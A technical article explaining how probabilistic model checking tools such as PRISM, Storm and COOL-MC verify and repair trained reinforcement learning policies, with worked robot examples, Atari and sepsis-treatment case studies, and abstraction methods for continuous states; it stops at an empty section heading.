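# Verifying and repairing trained reinforcement learning policies with probabilistic model checking

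## Trained policies, Markov chains and probability bounds

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program takes actions in an environment, collects numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to increase its total reward. The result is a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each situation the program can meet. Today this rule is usually a neural network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists autonomous driving and energy systems among the safety-critical fields where interest in using such policies has grown. Training alone does not guarantee a limit on how often the finished policy does harm.

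*Probabilistic model checking* is one way to get such a limit. It takes a mathematical model of a system that behaves partly at random and computes how likely a stated event is over all the runs the model allows. The method is much older than its use on neural networks. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace it to 1980s algorithms for verifying randomised programs, and describe later work on airbags, pacemakers and satellites. The three also built PRISM, one of the main tools. Another is Storm, which a group based mostly at RWTH Aachen University released as open source in 2017.

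To verify a trained policy, an engineer first writes down, or estimates from data, how the environment responds to each action. Combining this description with the policy gives a Markov chain, a model in which every state has fixed probabilities for what comes next. A model checker then computes the probability of the unsafe event. If that probability exceeds the limit, the engineer repairs the policy, which means changing it to meet the limit, usually as little as possible. The engineer then rebuilds the chain and checks it again, because the changed policy may visit different states and encounter different problems.

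### Why average reward and test runs fall short

A policy's average score does not always determine its collision rate. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for a collision, and every run ends one way or the other. An average of 0.9 then means that 5% of runs end in a collision. But designers often also subtract a small amount for each step to make the robot hurry. With that change, a fast robot can score the same as a slower one that crashes less often. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) makes the general point that a penalty only trades collisions off against progress and cannot enforce a probability bound. A designer can keep raising the penalty until collisions seem rare enough, but must still find out how rare they are.

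Counting failures in test runs is more direct and works well for common failures, but rare ones require many runs. If a policy fails with probability *p* per run, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, so a thousand runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) showed that random testing can miss rare failures in practice. The team, at DeepMind, trained simulated humanoids to stay standing, using just under 300,000 episodes. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than the training used, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. The team also ran random tests on 50 versions of a humanoid saved at different stages of training. Of these, 36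 never fell, and the tests gave no basis for choosing among them.

Better testing helps a good deal here. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent and used it to pick out dangerous starting positions. In the median case, this found a fall with 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. The approach assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to those of its predecessors, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will often be too low when the second network underrates some dangerous starts. Like all sampling, the approach also misses any failures that were not drawn, which weakens it as grounds for a guarantee.

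### From a policy to a Markov chain

The usual model of the environment is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a finite set of states, including a starting state; a finite set of actions; and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and each action available there. Labels such as "goal" or "collision" mark the states that matter. The next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the system reached the current state. An MDP used for training also has rewards, which can be ignored in verification.

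A robot with four states is enough to show the whole procedure. From "free" it has one action, which leads to "goal" with probability 0.5, to "near obstacle" with 0.3, and back to "free" with 0.2. From "near obstacle" it can either push on or back off. Pushing on leads to "goal" with probability 0.6, to "collision" with 0.2, and back to "near obstacle" with 0.2. Backing off leads to "free" with probability 0.8 and back to "near obstacle" with 0.2. A run ends at "goal" or "collision".

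While the choice near the obstacle is open, the question of how likely a collision is has no single answer. A policy settles it. Suppose the trained policy pushes on with probability *q* = 1/2 and otherwise backs off. Each action's probabilities then count with weight one half: the chance of moving from "near obstacle" to "collision" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the chance of staying put is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. What remains is the *induced Markov chain*, in which nothing is left to choose:

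| From | to free | to near obstacle | to goal | to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| near obstacle | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In principle, the method is the same when the policy is a neural network. The program that builds the chain feeds each state to the network, reads the action, and keeps only the transitions that follow from it. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects trained networks to Storm in this way.

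Other verifiers check only the network, to see whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden action. They are the more mature technology, according to Marzari and colleagues, but they leave out what happens after the action. A policy can pass such a check at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, as small errors compound. The Markov chain includes the environment's response, so it covers whole runs.

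### Computing the collision probability

Let *x* be the probability that the robot ever collides when it starts in "free", and *y* the same probability from "near obstacle". From "collision" the value is 1 and from "goal" it is 0. After one step the robot is in some next state and faces the same question there, so each unknown equals the average of the values at the next states, weighted by the chance of reaching them:

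*x* = 0.2*x* + 0.3*y*

*y* = 0.4*x* + 0.2*y* + 0.1

The first equation gives *x* = 0.375*y*. Substituting this into the second gives 0.65*y* = 0.1, so *y* is 0.1538 and *x* is 0.0577. This policy would therefore fail a requirement that the collision probability from "free" be at most 0.05.

This can't be seen from any single entry in the table. The shortest path to a collision, in which the robot moves straight to the obstacle and then into it, has probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, well within the limit. The rest of the collision probability comes from runs in which the robot lingers, or backs off and returns, before colliding.

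The method is the same for a chain with a million states. Unsafe states get the value 1. The model checker first searches the transition graph for states that cannot reach an unsafe state, and these get the value 0. Every other state gets one linear equation. Without this search, "goal" would also get an equation, but that equation would only set its value equal to itself, which any number satisfies.

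Without a fixed policy, a model checker can also compute the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could produce in the MDP. For the robot, always backing off gives a collision probability of 0 and always pushing on gives 0.094. The limit of 0.05 lies between them, so a smaller *q* can repair this policy, though the robot will take longer. If the lowest probability were above 0.05, no policy could meet the limit, and the engineer would have to change the robot, its surroundings or the requirement.

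### What a requirement can express

Model checkers need the requirement in a formal language, commonly *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL). The PCTL properties used here describe a set of runs and bound their total probability. In PRISM's notation, the robot's requirement is `P<=0.05 [ F collision ]`, where F means *eventually*, so `F collision` describes the runs in which the robot is in a collision state at some point. Given `P=? [ F collision ]` instead, the model checker computes the probability. PRISM's *The P operator* explains that on an MDP with no policy fixed, the bounded form holds only if every possible policy meets the bound.

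A robot that never moves satisfies any upper limit on the probability of eventually colliding, so such a limit doesn't ensure that the robot reaches its goal. The *until* operator can express both requirements. `P>=0.95 [ !collision U goal ]` requires the robot to reach the goal without colliding first, with probability at least 0.95. The example ends in one of its two final states with probability 1, so the probability of reaching the goal without colliding is 1 − 0.0577 = 0.9423, and the policy fails this requirement too. *Until* can also restrict the route. For example, the probability *z* of reaching the goal without coming near the obstacle satisfies *z* = 0.5 + 0.2*z*, so *z* = 0.625.

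*Step-bounded* properties cover only what happens within a given number of transitions. For example, `F<=4 collision` means a collision within four steps. The calculation starts with the value 0 for both "free" and "near obstacle", then puts the current values into the right-hand sides of the two equations above once per step. From "free", the probability of a collision is 0 within one step, 0.03 within two, 0.042 within three, 0.0492 within four and 0.0530 within five. The same policy therefore meets a limit of 0.05 over four steps but breaks it over five, so a bound with a short horizon is little help in judging a robot that will run all day.

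### Computed and estimated probabilities

Solving two equations by hand gives an exact answer, but for large chains, tools often use *value iteration*, which repeats the same substitution until the numbers hardly change. In *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) warn that the usual stopping rule does not guarantee the precision it appears to. In the robot example, stopping as soon as no value changes by more than 0.01 ends the procedure after the fourth round at 0.0492, which passes a policy that should fail. Real tools use much tighter settings, but they can show the same effect. In Volk and colleagues' example of a children's board game, loosening Storm's precision from one millionth to 0.1 lowered the computed best possible chance of winning from 0.631 to 0.582.

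Storm offers two remedies. The first narrows a lower and an upper bound on the answer until they are close enough, which removes the error from stopping early but leaves small rounding errors. The second uses exact arithmetic with fractions, which removes both errors but is slower; for the robot it gives 3/52. Each is meant to give a *sound bound*, a number that the true probability provably does not exceed, given the model of the environment. This guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the real chance of hitting the obstacle while pushing on is 0.3 but the model has 0.2, even an exact calculation gives the wrong answer about the robot.

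*Statistical model checking* estimates a probability by simulating runs of the model instead of solving equations. PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking* gives a formula for the number of runs, *N* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), which keeps the chance of an error larger than ε to at most δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, *N* is about 18,400, and for ε = 0.001 and the same δ it is 1.8 million. PRISM returns no verdict when the limit falls inside the margin of error. The robot's true value is only 0.0077 above its limit, so with δ = 0.05 even an estimate that was exactly right would need about 31,000 runs by this formula for PRISM to return a verdict.

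The formula is safe but requires more runs than necessary. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, an older method that is also safe and needs fewer runs when the probability is near 0 or 1. More worryingly, they found that many tools use intervals that miss the true value more often than their stated confidence allows. The standard textbook interval is one of these, and it does badly for the rare failures that matter in safety work. After a thousand runs with no failure, it has zero width, as if the failure rate were known to be zero.

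Simulation is still used mainly because of *state-space explosion*, in which each variable added to a model can multiply the number of states until the chain no longer fits in memory. Volk and colleagues' board game has 90 states with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each, and about 22,500 with four kinds and four pieces of each. The other common response is *abstraction*, which makes a smaller model by grouping many concrete states into one abstract state. The robot's "near obstacle" state is an abstraction because it stands for many positions, speeds and angles, and the 0.0577 depends on the assumption that one row of probabilities describes them all.

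## Checking a policy exactly when the environment's rules are known

An engineer can write down every rule of some environments, such as a board game or a simple simulated robot. A model checker can then compute the failure probability without sampling runs or merging states, if the chain fits in memory. The tool COOL-MC makes the chain more likely to fit by building only the part of the model that the trained policy can reach.

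### Building the chain state by state

The engineer first describes the environment in the PRISM language, which Storm also reads. A PRISM model consists of variables with fixed ranges and commands that change them. Each command gives the name of an action, the condition under which it is available, and the probabilities of its outcomes. The robot with four states looks like this:

```
mdp
module robot
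  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 free, 1 near obstacle, 2 goal, 3 collision
  [move] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=2) + 0.3:(s'=1) + 0.2:(s'=0);
  [push] s=1 -> 0.6:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=3) + 0.2:(s'=1);
  [back] s=1 -> 0.8:(s'=0) + 0.2:(s'=1);
  [stay] s>=2 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "collision" = s=3;
```

Here `s'` is the value of `s` after the step, so `0.2:(s'=3)` in the line for `push` is the 0.2 chance of a collision.

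COOL-MC feeds the initial state to the network and reads the chosen action. It looks up the possible results of that action in the PRISM model and adds them to the chain with their probabilities. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more, then passes the finished chain to Storm. If the robot always backs off, for example, the tool never adds the collision state, because no chosen action leads there.

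The tool calls the network without analysing its weights, so the number of layers does not affect the method. The method works with any program that returns an action for each state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this kind of check to language models, and Gross applies it to networks whose weights a language model wrote.

A network can also pick an action that is not available. Gross explains that COOL-MC then substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. If the robot's network chose `move` near the obstacle, the tool would use `back` because "b" comes before "p", and `back` happens to be the safe action. The computed probability therefore holds for the network together with this rule, and a real controller that handled unavailable actions differently could be more dangerous.

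### How much smaller the chain is

How much smaller the chain is than the full MDP depends on the environment. Gross and colleagues trained a simulated taxi to deliver two passengers without running out of fuel. The full MDP has 8,576 states and 39,608 transitions, but the trained taxi keeps to a few routes, so its chain has 252 states and 507 transitions.

The model of their collision-avoidance game shrank much less. An agent and two moving obstacles share a 10 × 10 grid, and the chain still contains all one million arrangements of the three. The policy keeps only one of the four actions in each state, though, which cuts the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million. As a result, Storm could check the chain on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, but could not handle the full MDP. Building the chain took 52 minutes and checking it took less than four. The method only delays state-space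 explosion. On a 12 × 12 grid, the chain has three times as many states, and the check failed.

### What the result depends on

The method requires a finite number of states and actions, so speeds and positions must take discrete values. It also requires a *memoryless* policy, one whose action depends only on the current state. Suppose a robot near an obstacle moves forward only after it has backed off twice. It then acts differently in the same "near obstacle" state at different times, so no single row of probabilities describes its behavior there. The engineer can fix this by adding the number of times the robot has backed off to the state, which makes the model larger.

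The PRISM model must also be accurate. COOL-MC lets the engineer train the policy in a separate simulator but does not check that the simulator matches the PRISM model. If they differ, the computed probability applies only to the PRISM model. Small errors in the model's probabilities can have large effects. Volk and colleagues studied a children's board game and let the probability of each die face vary by up to 1/36 around the fair value of 1/6. The best possible chance of winning, 0.63 with a fair die, could lie anywhere from 0.43 to 0.80.

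COOL-MC can account for one kind of uncertainty, which is imprecision in the policy's sensor readings. If a taxi's fuel gauge does not distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool keeps every action the policy would choose at any of those levels. Because a state can then have several possible actions, the result is a smaller MDP instead of a Markov chain, and Storm computes its best and worst cases.

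### Policies that choose at random

Many training algorithms produce a network that gives a probability for each action and then draws one at random. The original COOL-MC kept only the likeliest action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead keep every action with a probability above zero and weight its results by that probability, as in the calculation for the robot that pushes on half the time:

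*P*(*s*, *s*′) = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) · *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy picks action *a* in state *s*, and *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that this action leads to *s*′.

Gross and Spieker compared this method with the likeliest-action shortcut and with a check of the whole MDP that leaves the policy out. They used simplified versions of two Atari games, Freeway (a chicken crosses a road) and Crazy Climber (a climber dodges falling objects), and the collision-avoidance game. Each cell gives the probability, the number of states and the total time:

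| Event | Likeliest action only | Full random policy | Whole MDP, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7; 123 states; 2.5 s | 0.7; 496 states; 11 s | 1.0; 496 states; 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber: collides | 0.0; 8,192 states; 146 s | 1.0; 40,960 states; 1,313 s | 1.0; 40,960 states; 0.4 s |
| Avoidance: collides in under 100 steps | 0.84; 625 states; 1.5 s | 0.84; 15,625 states; 1,325 s | 1.0; 15,625 states; 2.0 s |

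In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gives a collision probability of 0, but the climber is certain to collide under the actual policy. This is probably because the query has no time limit, so an unlikely but dangerous action eventually gets chosen. The four-state robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it pushes on with probability 0.45, its most likely action is to back off, so the shortcut again gives a collision probability of 0. The true value is 0.053, which exceeds the limit of 0.05. The shortcut is correct only if the deployed system also always takes the most likely action, as some do.

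Checking the whole MDP gives the highest probability that any policy can achieve, rather than the trained policy's own probability. The result of 1.0 for Freeway means that some policy always gets the chicken across, whereas the trained one succeeds 70% of the time. Similarly, some policy is sure to collide if the result for collisions is 1.0, but this is no evidence against the trained policy.

The method also reduces the model's size much less when the policy is random. In these tests, the chain had as many states as the full MDP and 29% to 42% fewer transitions. It was also far slower to build. In the avoidance game, Storm built and checked the whole MDP in 2 seconds, while the smaller chain took 22 minutes. Since the chain is smaller, the extra time must come from building it state by state, which Gross and Spieker suggest could be made faster.

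### A policy for treating sepsis

Treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, requires repeated decisions about fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Gross (2026) checked a policy for these decisions in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*. The model is small enough for Storm to analyze in full, so the policy can be compared with the best possible one.

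Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built the model, described in *ICU-Sepsis*, from the hospital records of about 17,000 patients. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and grouped similar patient conditions into states. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses. The probability of moving from one state to another under a given treatment is the share of recorded cases in which that happened. A run ends in survival or death, judged at 90 days. Gross added a starting state, from which patients move to the other states in the proportions seen at admission, bringing the total to 717 states.

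The policy does not receive the number of the state. It receives 47 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and recent doses, which are averages for the patients grouped there. COOL-MC also uses these measurements to label states. The label `high_sofa`, for example, marks the states in the top quarter on SOFA, a score of organ failure. With these labels, Gross could ask about the course of treatment as well as its outcome:

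| Question | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best survival under any policy | `Pmax=? [ F survived ]` | 0.8751 |
| Worst survival under any policy | `Pmin=? [ F survived ]` | 0.633 |
| Lowest attainable chance of severe organ failure | `Pmin=? [ F high_sofa ]` | 0.4428 |
| Best chance of surviving without it | `Pmax=? [ !high_sofa U survived ]` | 0.4667 |
| Survival under the trained policy | `P=? [ F survived ]` | 0.8751 |
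| Survival with no treatment at any step, trained policy | `P=? [ no_treatment U survived ]` | 0.2159 |
| Maximum dose of both at some point, trained policy | `P=? [ F max_both ]` | 0.1029 |

The trained policy matches the best attainable survival to four decimal places, but its training made this likely. Gross first trained the network to copy an optimal policy that Storm had computed. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a filter replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. Without such help, the five standard algorithms that Choudhary and colleagues tested reached between 0.79 and 0.86. The match therefore shows that the network learned what it was taught, but it is little evidence of what reinforcement learning would find alone. The chain still reaches all 717 states, though its transitions fall from 112,821 to 35,045.

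None of these numbers is a survival rate for real patients. Choudhary and colleagues warn that their model should not guide medical practice, and their own tests support this. They left out any treatment that doctors had given 20 times or fewer in a given state. When they lowered this cut-off to 5, the best attainable survival rose from 0.88 to 0.96, compared with 0.77 in the records. They suspect that the optimal policy was exploiting rare treatments that had happened to go well. Storm would compute either figure correctly, and the difference comes entirely from the modellers' choice of cut-off for sparse data.

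The cut-off also hides some dangers. If a policy chooses a treatment that the model leaves out, the model substitutes a random choice among the common treatments for that state. A policy could therefore prescribe a dose that doctors avoid because it kills, and the chain would show the average result of the common treatments instead. For the same reason, choosing treatments at random gives a survival of 0.78 in this model, the same as the estimated policy of the doctors. The worst case of 0.633 is therefore only the lowest survival possible with common treatments.

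### What feature pruning revealed

Two policies can use different measurements and still have the same survival probability. To see which measurements this policy used, Gross applied *feature pruning*, a method from Gross and Spieker's *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024). It sets all the weights from one input to zero, so that the network can no longer use that input. COOL-MC then rebuilds the chain, and the change in the probability shows how much the policy's safety depended on that input. In the collision-avoidance game, removing the agent's horizontal position cut the chance of lasting 100 steps without a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. In a stock-trading game, removing the selling price did not change the risk of bankruptcy.

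For the sepsis policy, survival dropped most when the input recording fluid given in the previous four hours was removed. A second test, which shuffles one input's values to see whether the chosen action changes, ranked the same input first in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a rule could fail wherever past doses and present condition are less closely linked than in the training model.

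This warning is reasonable, but the tests show only that the network relies on the previous dose, not that it ignores everything else. The network had only 716 sets of measurements to learn from, each with a correct answer, so it may have used the previous dose partly as a convenient way to tell them apart. Checking it on measurements from individual patients, which vary around those averages, would help to decide between these explanations. In either case, the survival probability alone would not have revealed the problem.

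### Choosing what to check

The *unsafe label* determines which harms count, and it can only use information included in the state. A label can also be too broad. Gross marked the lowest quarter of states by blood pressure as "low blood pressure" and found that at least 52.7% of patients reach one under any policy. Every policy would fail a requirement to keep this share below 10%. The engineer would have to narrow the label to dangerously low pressure, or count only cases in which the policy withholds treatment.

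The right *horizon* depends on whether the task ends. Sepsis treatment ends in survival or death, so the query needs no time limit. A robot that works indefinitely with a small but steady risk will eventually collide with probability 1, so a query with no time limit is useless for comparing policies. One alternative is to limit the number of steps. Gross's study of platelet ordering found a 2.9% chance that a blood bank runs out within 200 steps, which at a steady rate would be about 14% over 1,000. Another is to compute the average time to failure. For the 10 × 10 avoidance game, Gross and colleagues found an average of 471 steps before a collision.

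Storm returns a number, so one calculation shows which thresholds the policy meets. The engineer should set the threshold before seeing that number, to avoid choosing one because the policy passes it. One way to set it is to start from the total harm that is acceptable. For example, a robot with a collision probability of 0.01 per run will have about ten collisions a day if it makes a thousand runs a day. The threshold also needs a margin for errors in the model. If the limit is 0.05 and the policy scores 0.049, a small error in the transition probabilities could mean that the true value is above the limit.

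Comparing the result with the best probability any policy could reach shows how much a repair could improve the policy. In the sepsis model, no policy can bring the probability of death below 0.1249, so retraining could meet a limit of 0.15 but not a limit of 0.10.

Such comparisons need care when there are several requirements, because the best value for each may come from a different policy. In Volk and colleagues' board game, the policy with the best chance of winning picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.77, while a policy optimized only for picking cherries does so with probability 0.91. Storm can also search for the best value of one property among the policies that meet a limit on another. When a property has a time limit, the best action may depend on how many steps remain, so a memoryless policy may not be able to achieve the best value.

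The comparison also requires the full MDP, which is often too large to check. In the 10 × 10 avoidance game, Storm could check the trained policy but ran out of memory on the MDP, so it could not determine whether a safer policy existed.

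## Bounding the risk when states are continuous

COOL-MC lists every state that the policy can reach, which is impossible when a state contains a continuous value such as an angle or a speed. If the values are rounded to a grid, the chain describes the rounded system, and the real one might fail more often. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use abstraction instead. Their finite model treats each group of states as at least as dangerous as its most dangerous member, so the computed failure probability can be too high but not too low.

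If each action has two possible outcomes, seven steps from one exact starting state produce at most 2⁷ = 128 runs, and a small Markov chain gives the exact failure probability. But a pendulum can start at infinitely many angles, and exact results for a thousand of them prove nothing about the angles in between. Grouping states gives a bound on the failure probability for a whole region of starting states.

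### Boxes of states

Bacci and Parker's algorithm, MOSAIC, groups states into boxes, each defined by a range for every variable. It needs a policy that always picks the same action in the same state, and an exact formula for how the environment responds. All the randomness comes from a *fault model*, which gives the probability that an action does not execute as intended. In the experiments, each action had a 0.2 probability of running twice instead of once, as might happen with a worn motor.

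The network may pick different actions in different parts of a box, so MOSAIC first cuts the box into pieces with one action each. For each action, it adds to the network a layer whose output is negative where the network picks that action and positive elsewhere. It then computes a lower and an upper bound on this output over the box. If both bounds are negative, the network picks the action everywhere in the box. If both are positive, it never picks the action there. Otherwise, MOSAIC halves the box along its longest side and repeats the check on each half.

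To find where each piece leads, MOSAIC uses *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a pole's angle is between 0.10 and 0.12 radians and its angular speed is between 0.5 and 0.6 radians per second. If the speed stays the same for 0.05 seconds, the new angle is between 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.125 and 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.150. The range of angles widens from 0.020 to 0.025 radians. The new box contains every state the pole can reach, but also some it cannot, such as an angle of 0.125 at a speed of 0.6, and this excess can build up from step to step.

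The boxes form an MDP. Each choice in this MDP selects which piece of the current box contains the real state, rather than an action as in an ordinary MDP, because the trained policy already fixes the actions. For each piece, the fault model gives the probabilities of the next boxes. A box that contains even one failure state counts as a failure. The model checker computes the maximum probability of failure within the time limit over all possible choices. The real system is always in one of the pieces, so its failure probability can't exceed this maximum. If the bound for a starting box is above the risk limit, MOSAIC splits that box and recomputes what follows from it.

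Bacci and Parker tested this on two standard control tasks. In the first, the policy must keep a pendulum upright, and the state has two variables, angle and angular speed. In the second, called cartpole, the policy must balance a pole on a cart by moving the cart left and right, and the state has four variables. Each policy was a network with three layers of 64 units, and the bounds covered seven steps. The pendulum model grew from about 160,000 states to 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and took roughly 50 minutes on a desktop computer. The cartpole model had about 75,000 states and took 30 minutes.

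Splitting revealed more regions of the pendulum's starting states with a bound of 0. For cartpole, Bacci's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), reports bounds near 0 for most starting states and up to 0.33 for a few. It also reports that the pendulum calculation ran out of time for any horizon beyond seven steps. Training episodes could last 1,000 steps, so these guarantees cover only a small part of a run.

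### Ranges of action probabilities

A policy that chooses actions at random is harder to analyse, because its action probabilities vary between states in the same group. Bacci and Parker extended their approach to such policies in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and the thesis describes the method in detail. The method assumes that actions always execute correctly and that the environment is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

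The finite model is now an *interval MDP*, which gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. If a policy brakes with probability 0.2 in one state of a group and 0.6 in another, the model's range must cover at least 0.2 to 0.6. The ranges here come from grouping states, but ranges can also come from having too little data.

The groups are *template polyhedra*, shapes whose sides must face in directions fixed in advance. Shapes with only horizontal and vertical sides are boxes, and adding diagonal sides makes them octagons. Slanted sides can follow the line where a policy switches actions, which boxes can only approximate with many small steps. To cover one region of a car-following policy, Bacci needed 450 rectangles or 334 octagons, but only 25 octagons when the slopes of their sides were adjusted to that policy.

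The network gives each action a score, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of an action is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all actions. To bound these probabilities, the method first finds the lowest and highest score of each action within the group. It finds each of these scores by solving a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables are 0 or 1 and indicate whether each unit in the network's hidden layers outputs zero or its input.

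The upper bound on an action's probability is calculated from its own highest score and the lowest scores of the other actions, and the lower bound from the reverse. If braking scores between 0 and 1 and accelerating scores between 0 and 2, the probability of braking is at most *e*¹ / (*e*¹ + *e*⁰) = 0.73 and at least *e*⁰ / (*e*⁰ + *e*²) = 0.12. The real range may be narrower, because the extreme scores may occur in different states. For the other actions, the formula printed in the thesis uses 1 minus the lowest score instead of the lowest score, which is probably a misprint. If two actions both always scored 0, that formula would give an upper bound of 0.27, although each action's probability is 0.5.

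### Computing the bound

*Robust value iteration* solves the interval MDP. It works like the step-by-step calculation for an ordinary chain, except that at every step it picks the probabilities within the ranges that make failure most likely. Let *V*ₖ(*G*) be the bound on failure within *k* steps from group *G*. It is 1 if *G* contains a failure state. Otherwise *V*₀(*G*) is 0, and for larger *k*

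*V*ₖ(*G*) = max over θ of Σₐ θ(*a*) · *V*ₖ₋₁(*G*ₐ)

Here *G*ₐ is a group that contains every state reachable from *G* by action *a*, and the action probabilities θ(*a*) lie within their ranges and add up to 1. To find the maximum, the model checker gives every action its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the rest, starting with the action that leads to the most dangerous group. If the method has split *G* into pieces, the model checker takes the highest value among them. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) reverses this calculation to design controllers. It picks the best action and the least favorable probabilities, which gives a guaranteed minimum probability of success.

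The main theorem is that the real probability of failure within *k* steps from any state in *G* is at most *V*ₖ(*G*). The proof is by induction on *k*. For zero steps, the real probability is 1 only if the state is a failure state, and then *V*₀(*G*) is also 1. Suppose the claim holds for *k* − 1 steps, and take a state *s* in a group *G* without failure states. The failure probability at *s* is the average of the failure probabilities at the next states, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. The state reached by action *a* lies in *G*ₐ, so its failure probability is at most *V*ₖ₋₁(*G*ₐ). The policy's action probabilities at *s* lie within the ranges and add up to 1, so they are one of the options for θ. *V*ₖ(*G*) is the maximum over all these options, so it is at least the real failure probability.

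Bacci's proof sets every probability to its upper bound. These values can add up to more than 1, which an interval MDP does not allow. Using the policy's actual probabilities instead avoids this problem, so the theorem still holds.

### How splitting tightens the bound

In this example, a robot's state is its exact distance *d* from an obstacle, between 1 and 3 meters. At each step it either advances 1 meter or backs off 1 meter, but never beyond 3 meters. Coming closer than 1 meter counts as a collision. The policy advances with probability 0.4*d* − 0.3, which is 0.1 at 1 meter, 0.5 at 2 meters and 0.9 at 3 meters. We want to know how likely a collision is within two steps.

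With all distances in one group, the probability of advancing ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Advancing leads to a distance between 0 and 2 meters. This range includes collisions, so the model counts advancing as a collision. The bound for one step is therefore 0.9. Backing off leads back into the same group, so the bound for two steps is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

Now split the group at 2 meters. In the near group, the probability of advancing is at most 0.5, and advancing counts as a collision. In the far group it is at most 0.9, but advancing only leads to the near group. The bounds for one step are 0.5 and 0. For two steps they are:

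| Starting distance | Calculation | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 m, one group | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 1 to 2 m, after the split | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 to 3 m, after the split | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.45 |

The single group's risk bound was so pessimistic because it combined the robot's highest probability of advancing, which occurs at 3 meters, with the danger of advancing, which exists only below 2 meters.

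The new bounds are close to the true collision probability for a robot that starts just under 2 or 3 meters away, but not for every robot in those groups. A robot that starts at exactly 2 meters collides only if it advances twice, which has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, but its bound is 0.45. Halving both groups again lowers the bound for starts between 2 and 2.5 meters to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Further splits would bring the bound for a start at 2 meters closer to 0.05 but would create more groups.

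### Choosing where to split

Too many splits make the model too large to check, so the method splits a group only if the range of some action's probability is wider than a chosen limit, φ. Solving the optimization problems is slow, so the method first runs the network on random states in the group. If some action's probability already varies by more than φ across those states, the method splits the group without solving them first.

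To choose the cut, the method considers each direction in which the group has a side and lines up the sampled states along it. It rescales the probabilities of the chosen action so that they run from 0 to 1. It then tries every cutting point and keeps the one with the lowest *cross-entropy*:

*H* = −(1/*m*) Σᵢ [ *y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ) ]

Here *m* is the number of samples, *p*ᵢ is the rescaled probability at sample *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 on one side of the cut and 0 on the other. The value is low when high probabilities fall on one side and low ones on the other. If the probability rises steadily along the line, the best cut is where *p* crosses one half. In the robot example, this is at 2 meters, and each of the two groups has a range of 0.4 instead of 0.8. Samples with rare probabilities get extra weight so that a few unusual states still affect the cut, and a minimum size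 prevents very thin slices.

A narrow probability range at each step does not guarantee a tight bound over many steps. Bacci argues that if every range is narrower than φ, the range for a path of *k* steps is narrower than φᵏ, but this is not true in general. If an action's probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 at each of two steps, the probability of taking it twice is between 0.16 and 0.36. That range is 0.2 wide, whereas Bacci's argument would limit it to about 0.04.

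The splitting rule also depends only on what the policy does, not on what happens afterwards. A large group of states in which the policy behaves almost the same everywhere is therefore not split, even if only a small part of it is dangerous. Bacci suggests also splitting groups whose upper and lower bounds on the failure probability are far apart.

### What the bounds looked like

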